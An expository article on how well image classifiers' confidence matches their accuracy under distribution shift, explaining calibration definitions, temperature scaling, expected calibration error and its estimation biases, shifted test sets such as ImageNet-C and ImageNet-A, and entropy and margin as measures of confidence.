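# Calibration and Overconfidence of Image Classifiers under Distribution Shift

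## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a dog breed, a kind of vehicle or a diagnosis. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which also give a probability for every class on the list. Users often act on the probability of the chosen class as well as on the class itself. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle is present, and that a diagnostic system should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Neither safeguard works if the probability stays high on images that the network gets wrong.

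Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed rates of success. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting. On days when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80%, it should rain about 80% of the time. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts, because a single dry day is consistent with an 80% chance of rain. A classifier's calibration is checked on a set of test images, and a good result holds for images of that kind. The same network may be poorly calibrated on blurred photographs, drawings or scans from another hospital. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data encountered in use a distribution shift.

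### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z₁ to zₙ of n classes into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With three classes and logits (4, 2, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, and the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.87.

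The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so (14, 12, 10) gives the same three values. The formula also has no option for "none of these", so the probabilities of the listed classes sum to 1 whatever the image shows.

This arithmetic does not ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.87 are correct 87% of the time, but training gives some reason to hope they will be. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class, and its expected value is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies. However, that result applies to the whole population of images, while a network trains on a finite sample, which a large network can fit almost perfectly.

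### Three definitions of calibration

Take 100 images that a network classifies with confidence 0.8 each. If about 80 of the answers are right, the network is calibrated at that level. If 65 are right it is overconfident, and if 90 are right it is underconfident. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(Y = ŷ | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Y is the true class, ŷ the predicted class and p̂ the confidence. This is top-label calibration, also called confidence calibration, and it ignores every probability except the largest.

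Classwise calibration puts a condition on each class k separately:

P(Y = k | pₖ = s) = s

Of all the images to which the network gives probability 0.1 for "fox", one in ten should show a fox, whether or not "fox" was the predicted class. Calibration of the whole probability vector is stricter still:

P(Y = k | p₁ = s₁, …, pₙ = sₙ) = sₖ, for every class k

Images that receive (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) should divide 70, 20 and 10 per cent among the three classes.

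Whole-vector calibration implies both weaker forms, confidence calibration and classwise calibration, but these do not always imply each other. In a constructed example of 40 images from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier satisfies the classwise condition but is right on only 7 of the 20 images where its confidence is 0.4, a rate of 0.35. The classwise condition pools all images that received a probability of 0.4 for a given class, including those where another class had a higher probability, and the errors cancel.

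Researchers nevertheless settle for top-label calibration, largely because whole-vector calibration is impractical. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, note that it is already infeasible to achieve or verify with four or five classes, and ImageNet, the photograph collection used for most results on this subject, has 1,000.

The weakness of the top-label form is that it averages over predicted classes. Gupta and Ramdas imagine two equally common groups of patients, each told that they have a particular disease with probability 0.6. The diagnosis is right 20% of the time in one group and always right in the other. The average is 60%, so the classifier counts as calibrated even though the figure misleads every patient. A ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) showed a milder version of this problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs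 in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another.

Gupta and Ramdas therefore propose conditioning on the predicted class as well. They call only this stricter version "top-label calibration", which invites confusion with the common usage of the term. The two definitions are also easy to mix up in substance. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, state the ordinary definition but illustrate it with 100 images all labelled "dog" with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should contain a dog. The ordinary definition requires 80% accuracy only across all predictions made with confidence 0.8, not within each predicted class.

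### Temperature scaling

If a network is consistently overconfident, the simplest correction is to shrink all its logits. Temperature scaling divides them by one positive number T before the softmax. T = 1 changes nothing, a higher T lowers confidence, and a lower T raises it. At T = 2, for example, the logits (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0), the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.67. Dividing by a positive number does not reorder the classes, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same.

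Temperature scaling runs the network once on labelled images it did not train on, stores the logits, and picks the temperature T that minimises the average cross-entropy. The network's weights stay fixed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that this loss is convex in 1/T, so any suitable optimiser finds the minimum, and that raising T always raises the predictive entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes. Among all corrections that apply a linear map to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a predicted class.

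If the network classifies every held-out image correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and the rescaled network becomes certain of every prediction. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 to prevent this, but that rule would also block the correction of an underconfident network, which needs a temperature below 1.

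Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether binary forecasts "vary too much" or too little. The method assumes that one number will work for all images. Guo and colleagues also explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test images come from the same distribution. How well a temperature fitted on clean images works on shifted ones is a separate question.

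### The 2017 finding of overconfidence

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues later re-examined this with newer networks. They first compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), roughly the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet.

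The wider survey covered six image datasets and several text-classification tasks, and calibration error was typically between 4 and 10%. On ImageNet it was 5.48% for a 152-layer ResNet and 6.28% for a 161-layer DenseNet. Temperature scaling reduced these to 1.86% and 1.99%, and reduced the error of the CIFAR-100 ResNet to 1.26%. The contrast between old and new networks was much weaker on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, the dataset used in the well-known comparison. On CIFAR-10, LeNet had an error of 3.02%, a DenseNet 3.28% and the 110-layer ResNet 4.6%.

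Guo and colleagues also varied the design of their networks. Calibration error rose with greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation (which rescales activations inside the network during training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim to have established causes, but they offered a mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, got worse.

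This understandably became the standard account. It overturned an accepted result, held across several architectures, and came with a remedy, temperature scaling, that takes a fraction of a second to fit and is now included in the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn. But later work has broadened the claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing that modern networks "including transformers" can become overconfident, although they tested only convolutional networks on images, and averaging and recurrent networks on text. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) also found several recent models underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Guo and colleagues made all their 2017 measurements on clean test sets, so their results are not evidence about shifted images.

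### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, write this as q(x) ≠ p(x) with q(y | x) = p(y | x), where p describes the training data and q the new data. Noise and blur are the usual examples. Calibration can still fail, because top-label calibration depends on the average accuracy over all images that share a confidence. Suppose that, among images at confidence 0.8, the network classifies 95% of easy ones and 65% of hard ones correctly. If the two kinds are equally common, accuracy at that confidence is 80%. If hard images make up nine tenths of the group after the shift, accuracy drops to 68% while confidence remains 0.8.

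Label shift changes the proportions of the classes but not the appearance of each class, as when a screening tool moves from a general clinic to a specialist hospital. It is comparatively easy to handle if the classifier is well calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues, whose survey leaves out other shifts, give a two-class example. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives and then used where positives are four times as common as negatives, the threshold for calling a case positive should drop from a probability of 0.5 to 0.2. This adjustment requires knowing the new proportions.

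Test images may also show subtypes of a known class that were absent from the training data. If the training images for "dog" were all terriers and spaniels, a greyhound would be an unseen subtype, though "dog" would still be the right label. Formally this is covariate shift, since the rule relating images to labels has not changed, but the image may be sharp and typical of its subtype. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, built a small dataset, Icons-50, partly to test "unexpected instances of known classes". Their later revision of the paper concentrates on corruptions instead.

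Top-label calibration has no ordinary meaning for images that belong to none of a classifier's classes. When a classifier of dog breeds receives a photograph of a teapot, every available answer is wrong. Accuracy is zero at every level of confidence, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero, but softmax over n classes cannot give a top probability below 1/n. One can still test whether confidence is lower on such images than on familiar ones, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. Tian and colleagues observe that research on calibration has concentrated on covariate shift, while research on detection has concentrated on new classes. They call new classes "concept shift", whereas *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes them as a shift in the label distribution, a phrase easily mistaken for label shift.

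### The test sets

A handful of public collections supply most of the shifted images on which researchers measure calibration:

- CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply synthetic corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression to existing test images at five severities (Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe both).
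- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
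- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all 1,000 classes.
- WILDS brings together datasets whose shifts arise in practice, among them tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different years.
- DomainNet has photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art and other styles of image for one shared list of classes.

Results on the same collection are not always comparable. ImageNet-C has 15 standard corruption types, which make up 75 test sets, plus one spare type for each of its four categories. Hekler and colleagues average over all 19 types, or 95 sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions and ask researchers to declare it if they do, because blur, for example, is no longer an unfamiliar shift for a network trained on it. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R overlap so much in content that *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain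 Generalization?* (2024) treats the sketches as semantically a subset of the renditions, so agreement between results on the two is weaker confirmation than it appears.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the ImageNet shifts, but the tested models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. Even a faithful repeat of a collection procedure can therefore change how difficult a test set is, and so change the accuracy that confidence should match.

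*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts predictions on ImageNet-R to the 200 classes present in the dataset. If the softmax is also computed over only those classes, its denominator has fewer terms, so the confidence in each remaining class rises. In the earlier example, removing the class with logit 2 raises the confidence from 0.87 to 0.98. Two laboratories can therefore report different calibration errors on such datasets from identical logits, depending on which classes they include in the softmax.

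ImageNet-A results need the most careful interpretation because the images were selected using classifier predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear, single-object pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly images downloaded, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 made the final set. Estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90%.

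The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A have zero accuracy on it by construction, so their calibration error equals their average confidence. Similar networks also score low. A DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, reached about 2% accuracy, compared with 90% or more for ordinary classifiers on normal photographs of the same classes. A large overconfidence figure for a ResNet-50 or a similar network on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects how the images were selected. A newer network that makes different errors has an advantage unrelated to how it assigns probabilities.

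## Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Researchers measure calibration by grouping test images into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct predictions. They use bins because a network rarely gives two images exactly the same confidence, and a single prediction, which is either right or wrong, is not enough to estimate accuracy.

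### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

With N images divided among M bins, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

where nₘ is the number of images in bin m, accₘ their accuracy and confₘ their mean confidence. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E as "estimated", since the figure comes from a finite sample.

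Suppose a network gives only three levels of confidence, and we test it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 shifted images. We group the images into bins by confidence level. Each bin adds to the calibration error the gap between its confidence and accuracy, multiplied by its share of the images.

| Confidence | Clean images | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution | Shifted images | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
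| 0.95 | 600 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.0120 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0800 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0150 | 350 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.0805 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 250 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.0325 |
| ECE | | | | 0.027 | | | | 0.193 |

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, and it can be computed without bins. On the clean images, mean confidence is 0.840 and accuracy is 0.813, a gap of 0.027. On the shifted images, mean confidence is 0.755 and accuracy is 0.562, a gap of 0.193. The gap grew because confidence fell by only 8.5 percentage points while accuracy fell by 25.1.

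The signed gap equals the ECE on both sets because no bin is underconfident. The two measures differ when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. For example, suppose 500 images have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and another 500 have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the signed gap is zero, but the ECE is 0.10. The absolute signed gap cannot exceed the ECE computed on the same images.

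The two measures therefore complement each other. ECE has no sign, so an ECE of 0.05 could describe an overconfident network or an underconfident one. This matters because Hekler and colleagues found that some recent models are underconfident on clean photographs. If such a network becomes overconfident by the same amount on shifted images, its ECE does not change.

### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

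A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it. In the example, the points under distribution shift are (0.95, 0.75), (0.75, 0.52) and (0.45, 0.32). Someone who acts only on predictions above a confidence threshold can use the diagram to see the gap between confidence and accuracy in that range.

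Silva Filho and colleagues show that plotting a point in a reliability diagram at the centre of its bin, instead of at the bin's mean confidence, can misplace it by up to half the bin's width. A calibrated network may then look miscalibrated, or the reverse. The points also don't show how many images they represent, so many authors add a histogram of confidence below the diagram.

Error bars help for the same reason. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. The observed rate is 53%, but a standard 95% binomial interval runs from about 27% to 79%. This includes the whole forecast range, so the result is compatible with good calibration. Such intervals treat the bins and their averages as fixed. A more accurate method, consistency resampling, repeatedly simulates outcomes for a forecaster whose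 probabilities are correct and records how far the points fall from the diagonal by chance.

Most papers use 15 bins of equal width, according to Roelofs and colleagues. Image classifiers often give most of their predictions a confidence close to 1, so the highest bin can hold most of the test set while the lower bins are nearly empty. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within the highest bin. If half its images have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.99, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.95, the bin's gap is zero.

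Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of images. They divide the confidence range that contains most predictions more finely, and they avoid accuracies computed from two or three images. But their edges depend on the data, so the third bin on a clean set and the third bin on a shifted set may cover different levels of confidence. If few predictions have low confidence, one bin may also span a wide range, in which overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out.

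There is no agreed number of bins. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) cites one recommendation of 10 to 20 bins and another of the square root of the number of images, which is about 224 bins for 50,000 images. Two papers can therefore correctly report different ECEs for the same predictions.

### Errors by class and large errors

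Classwise ECE measures calibration for every class rather than only for the top label. For each class, it bins the predicted probabilities and compares the average probability in each bin with how often the class occurs there, then averages the results over the classes. This can reveal that a network gives "fox" too much probability and "wolf" too little. In an example by Silva Filho and colleagues with 30 invented predictions over three classes, the top-label ECE is 0.212 and the classwise ECE is 0.179.

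Averaging over many classes makes classwise ECE small. With K classes, both the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies average 1/K per class, so classwise ECE cannot exceed 2/K. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the limit is 0.002, so a classwise ECE of 0.0005 does not indicate good calibration. For the same reason, results from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

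Adaptive calibration error (ACE) replaces equal-width bins with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. In its original form, it bins each class separately and averages over all classes and bins, so the 2/K ceiling also applies. Like ECE, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report both ECE and ACE on shifted images and describe ACE as a remedy for unstable estimates where confidence values are sparse.

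RMS calibration error keeps the top-label bins but squares the gaps:

RMS = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − confₘ)² )

In the example, the RMS error is 0.031 on the clean images and 0.197 on the shifted ones, close to the ECEs because the gaps in each set are of similar size. RMS error is well above ECE when a small group of predictions is badly calibrated. If 950 images are calibrated and 50 have a gap of 0.40, the ECE is only 0.02, while the RMS error is 0.09. Roelofs and colleagues use the squared form because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do the most harm. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, so a bin with a single image can determine the result.

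### Zero calibration error without any skill

A classifier can have an ECE of zero without using the image. Suppose 10% of the scans in a screening programme show a disease, and a classifier gives every scan a probability of 0.1 for disease and 0.9 for health. It always predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its top-label and classwise ECE are both zero, but it misses every case of the disease.

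A second classifier answers "healthy" for some images and "diseased" for others, always with confidence 0.99, and is right 97% of the time. Its ECE is 0.02, so the constant classifier is better by ECE alone.

Proper scoring rules avoid this result. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Two such rules are common in image classification:

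- The Brier score of one image is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)², where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2, although some authors halve it.
- Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the training cross-entropy computed on test images.

In the screening example, the constant classifier has a Brier score of 0.18 and an NLL of 0.33. The second classifier does better, with a Brier score of 0.059 and an NLL of 0.15 (lower is better for both).

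The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. With the earlier probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the Brier score is 0.03 and the NLL is 0.14 if the first class is correct. If the second is correct, they rise to 1.53 and 2.14. One image can add at most 2 to the Brier total, but its NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so a few images can dominate the average NLL. Both rules also assume one correct label per image, which is awkward when people disagree about what the image shows.

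The drawback of a proper score is that it mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the standard decomposition into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the distance between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Refinement loss is the uncertainty that would remain if every probability were corrected to its observed frequency.

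The running example shows how much this matters under shift. To keep the arithmetic short, the score uses only the confidence. A right answer scores (1 − confidence)² and a wrong one scores confidence². The average score in each bin is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.001 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
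| Shifted | 0.039 | 0.217 | 0.256 |

The total doubles, but about 70% of the increase comes from refinement. The shifted images are harder to classify, and the network separates its correct answers from its errors less well. Rescaling its confidence would remove only the other 30% of the increase. A worse Brier score or NLL on shifted images is therefore not by itself evidence of worse calibration. The calibration loss in this version is the square of the RMS error.

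### Why small test sets inflate the error

Imagine a bin of 20 images with confidence 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated network. On average 16 predictions are right, but in any one sample the number may be 14 or 18. Both outcomes produce a gap of 0.10. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. For n images with true accuracy p, the expected gap from chance alone is roughly

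0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

which is 0.07 for 20 images and 0.007 for 2,000.

The same calculation also works for a whole test set. If a perfectly calibrated network's predictions fill 15 bins equally, with accuracy around 0.8 in each, its expected ECE is about 0.006 on 50,000 images, 0.04 on 1,000 and 0.09 on 200. If the 50,000 images are the clean set and the 200 are scans from a new hospital, the measured ECE would be roughly sixteen times higher on the scans, even though the network is equally well calibrated on both.

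Roelofs and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated network with the same spread of confidence as a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They drew 200 images at a time and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the estimates were systematically too high. The bias is worst for well-calibrated networks, because random errors mostly cancel when the true gap is large. If a bin's true gap is 0.20, the measured gap might be 0.17 in one sample and 0.23 in another, but the average stays near 0.20.

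With enough data, the bias changes from upward to downward. Chance deviations vanish, but overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin still cancel, so the binned estimate falls below the true calibration error. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but makes the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins.

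The bias can also change which post-hoc correction is chosen. Roelofs and colleagues compared three corrections on ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Selecting by standard ECE matched their reference choice for three of the ten networks, and selecting by their own estimator matched it for seven. The reference is itself an estimate, based on smooth curves fitted to the data, so these counts are only suggestive.

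#### Debiased estimates

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance would be expected to produce. For squared gaps the correction is simple, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it. Each bin contributes

(acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc) / (n − 1)

A bin of 20 images with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.7 has a squared gap of 0.0100 and a correction of 0.0111. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative result, so the ten-point gap is no evidence of miscalibration. With 2,000 images, the correction shrinks to 0.0001 and nearly all of the squared gap remains. The review also warns that statistical tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often.

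Absolute gaps have no such exact formula. The usual workaround, explained in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), is to treat the observed accuracy of each bin as the mean of a normal distribution, draw new accuracies from it many times, and recompute the ECE each time. The average increase over the original ECE approximates the bias, which is then subtracted. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), which proposed this method, calls it heuristic. It also notes that the overestimate may differ between models, which can change their ranking even when all of them are tested on the same images.

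These corrections can fail in very small bins. If the classifier gets all five images in a bin right, acc(1 − acc) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though five images are too few to establish an accuracy of 100%.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different remedy, which increases the number of equal-mass bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. It was less biased than the debiased estimator for miscalibrated networks but did worse for calibrated ones, and a comparison under shift often involves both conditions. Their method also assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. Their argument for this assumption explicitly sets aside differences between the data splits, so the assumption needs checking on shifted images.

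#### Estimates without bins

Smoothed estimators replace the bins with a moving average. To estimate the accuracy at confidence 0.80, they average over all predictions, giving more weight to those near 0.80. The result doesn't jump when an image's confidence crosses a bin edge, but someone must choose the width of the average, which plays the same role as the number of bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that sets the width automatically, though it reports a smoothed quantity rather than the usual calibration error.

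Their own estimator, V-ECE, starts from a different idea. It fits a correction of the probabilities on part of the test set and applies it to the rest. For top-label confidence, the rule for each held-out image is short:

- where the fitted correction lowers the confidence, the image contributes confidence minus correctness, with correctness equal to 1 or 0;
- where the correction raises the confidence, it contributes correctness minus confidence.

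The average equals the true calibration error if every correction points in the right direction. A wrong direction can only reduce its expected value, so V-ECE is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true error. On a small shifted set, it is more likely to underestimate miscalibration than to overestimate it, whereas binned ECE usually overestimates it. V-ECE can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In the shifted example, where the right correction lowers every confidence, V-ECE equals the signed gap of 0.193.

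Berta and colleagues compared estimators on partly synthetic tasks, where the true error is known. They report that V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 two-class estimators and the most accurate of five multiclass ones. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in a very simple setting, so choosing an estimator means choosing between an upward and a downward bias.

A researcher without any of these tools can still make a fair comparison by drawing random subsets of the clean set, each as large as the shifted set, and computing the ECE on each subset with the same bins. If the shifted ECE is well above the range of these values, sample size does not explain the difference.

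### Pooled domains

Calibration errors can cancel between groups of images as well as within a bin. In the earlier example of covariate shift, accuracy at confidence 0.8 is 95% on the easy images and 65% on the hard ones. Each group has an ECE of 0.15, but an equal mixture of the two has an ECE of zero.

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) treated each corruption at each severity in ImageNet-C as a separate domain and the uncorrupted images as one more, for 76 in all. When they fitted a single temperature to pooled images from several domains, a ResNet-50 looked well calibrated on the pool but much worse on most of the individual domains. Their opening illustration uses 41 of the 76 domains, which they describe as the easier setting.

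Their main experiments measure the size of the effect. The table below gives results, as percentages, on held-out images from the domains used to fit the temperature. For ImageNet-C, these domains are the clean images and the corruptions at severities 1 and 5. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, and each of its domains is one laboratory experiment. BiT-M-R50 is related to ResNet-50 but was pretrained on a larger image collection.

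| Network and images | Temperature scaling | Pooled ECE | Mean ECE per domain | Mean absolute signed gap per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | no | 5.40 | 7.36 | 5.88 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | yes | 1.09 | 5.80 | 4.74 |
| BiT-M-R50, ImageNet-C | no | 0.90 | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| BiT-M-R50, ImageNet-C | yes | 0.89 | 6.99 | 6.16 |
| ResNeXt-50, RxRx1 | no | 25.26 | 25.30 | 25.32 |
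| ResNeXt-50, RxRx1 | yes | 5.90 | 9.39 | 8.55 |

Temperature scaling removes four fifths of the ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-C when measured by pooled ECE, but only about one fifth when measured by the average over domains. The discrepancy is more striking for BiT-M-R50, whose pooled ECE is below 1% before any correction even though its confidence and accuracy differ by about 6 points in a typical domain.

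On the microscope images, pooling is harmless before temperature scaling. The pooled and per-domain calibration errors of the ResNeXt-50 (another convolutional network) are practically the same, as one would expect if it were overconfident in every experiment and no errors cancelled. Scaling with a single temperature then lowers confidence in every domain, but too much in some and too little in others, so the pooled and per-domain errors diverge. A single temperature fitted to pooled data tends to have this effect because it balances overconfidence in some domains against underconfidence in others.

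Part of the per-domain ECE on ImageNet-C is probably noise. Yu and colleagues evaluated on 200 classes and half of each fitting domain's images, which leaves about 5,000 images per domain, split into 100 bins averaging 50 images each. Their method, which predicts a separate temperature for each image, reduced the ResNet-50's mean signed gap per domain to 1.28 points, but its per-domain ECE only to 3.84. Small bins probably explain at least some of that difference. The last column of the table is therefore better evidence because it doesn't depend on bins, and it still shows an average gap of 4.74 points even though the pooled ECE is 1.09.

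Yu and colleagues prevent this cancellation by computing the ECE for each domain and averaging the results with equal weight. The average still does not show which domain is worst or whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident there, so a hospital that wants to use a classifier needs the result for its own scanner.

### What a comparison under shift should report

A useful comparison reports the accuracy, signed gap, a binned error and a proper score for each domain, with intervals and the number of images. The table reports these for the running example, using the confidence-only Brier score from above as the proper score. Its last row gives the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would have by chance.

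| | Clean | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 0.813 (0.789 to 0.837) | 0.562 (0.531 to 0.593) |
| Signed gap (95% interval) | 0.027 (0.005 to 0.049) | 0.193 (0.164 to 0.222) |
| ECE, three bins | 0.027 | 0.193 |
| Confidence-only Brier score | 0.128 | 0.256 |
| ECE expected by chance | 0.014 | 0.016 |

Chance alone could account for about half of the clean ECE, while the shifted ECE is twelve times the chance level. The signed gap is the easiest of these figures to trust on a small domain because it is an ordinary average, with no upward bias and a simple standard error. With only 100 shifted images, its interval would widen to about 0.10 to 0.28, which would still show overconfidence but be too wide to rank two networks whose gaps differ by a few points.

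For ECE, Roelofs and colleagues note that resampling the test images estimates the variance. It does not remove the bias, so one should pair the resulting confidence interval with a debiased estimate or with clean subsets of equal size. ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each photograph, and a medical set may contain several scans of one patient. Treating these images as independent makes the intervals too narrow, so one should resample by photograph or patient, keeping all the images from each together.

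Vennos and colleagues object that ECE ranks models but gives little guidance on whether any one model is calibrated well enough. They propose a likelihood-ratio test, which fits a shift and a scale for the log-odds of every class but one and checks whether the adjusted probabilities fit the labels significantly better than the original ones. This requires 18 parameters for ten classes and 1,998 for ImageNet, far too many for a small shifted dataset. On a large dataset, almost any network will fail the test, so the size of the calibration gap is more informative than whether the network passes.

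## Entropy, top probability and margin as measures of confidence

ECE and the signed gap use only the probability of the predicted class. The other probabilities also carry information about how certain a prediction is, and two common measures draw on them. The margin is the difference between the two largest probabilities, though some authors compute it from logits instead. Predictive entropy uses every class:

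H(p) = − Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n classes are equally likely.

Two ten-class predictions with the same top probability can differ widely on the other measures:

| Prediction | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Entropy ÷ ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
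| 0.6 on one class, 0.4 on another | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 on one class, 0.4 spread evenly over nine | 0.6 | 0.56 | 1.55 | 0.67 |

Entropy and margin can differ on which of two predictions is more certain. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.6 on each of two images. On the first image, one other class gets the remaining 0.4, so the entropy is low (0.67) but the margin is small (0.2). On the second, the remaining 0.4 is spread evenly over nine classes, so the entropy (1.55) and the margin (0.56) are both higher. If the probabilities are accurate, each prediction has a 60% chance of being right, so top probability is the best guide to whether the predicted class is correct. Entropy can even be lower for a prediction that is less likely to be right. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, well below 1.55, but is right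 only half the time. Entropy is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how many diagnoses remain plausible.

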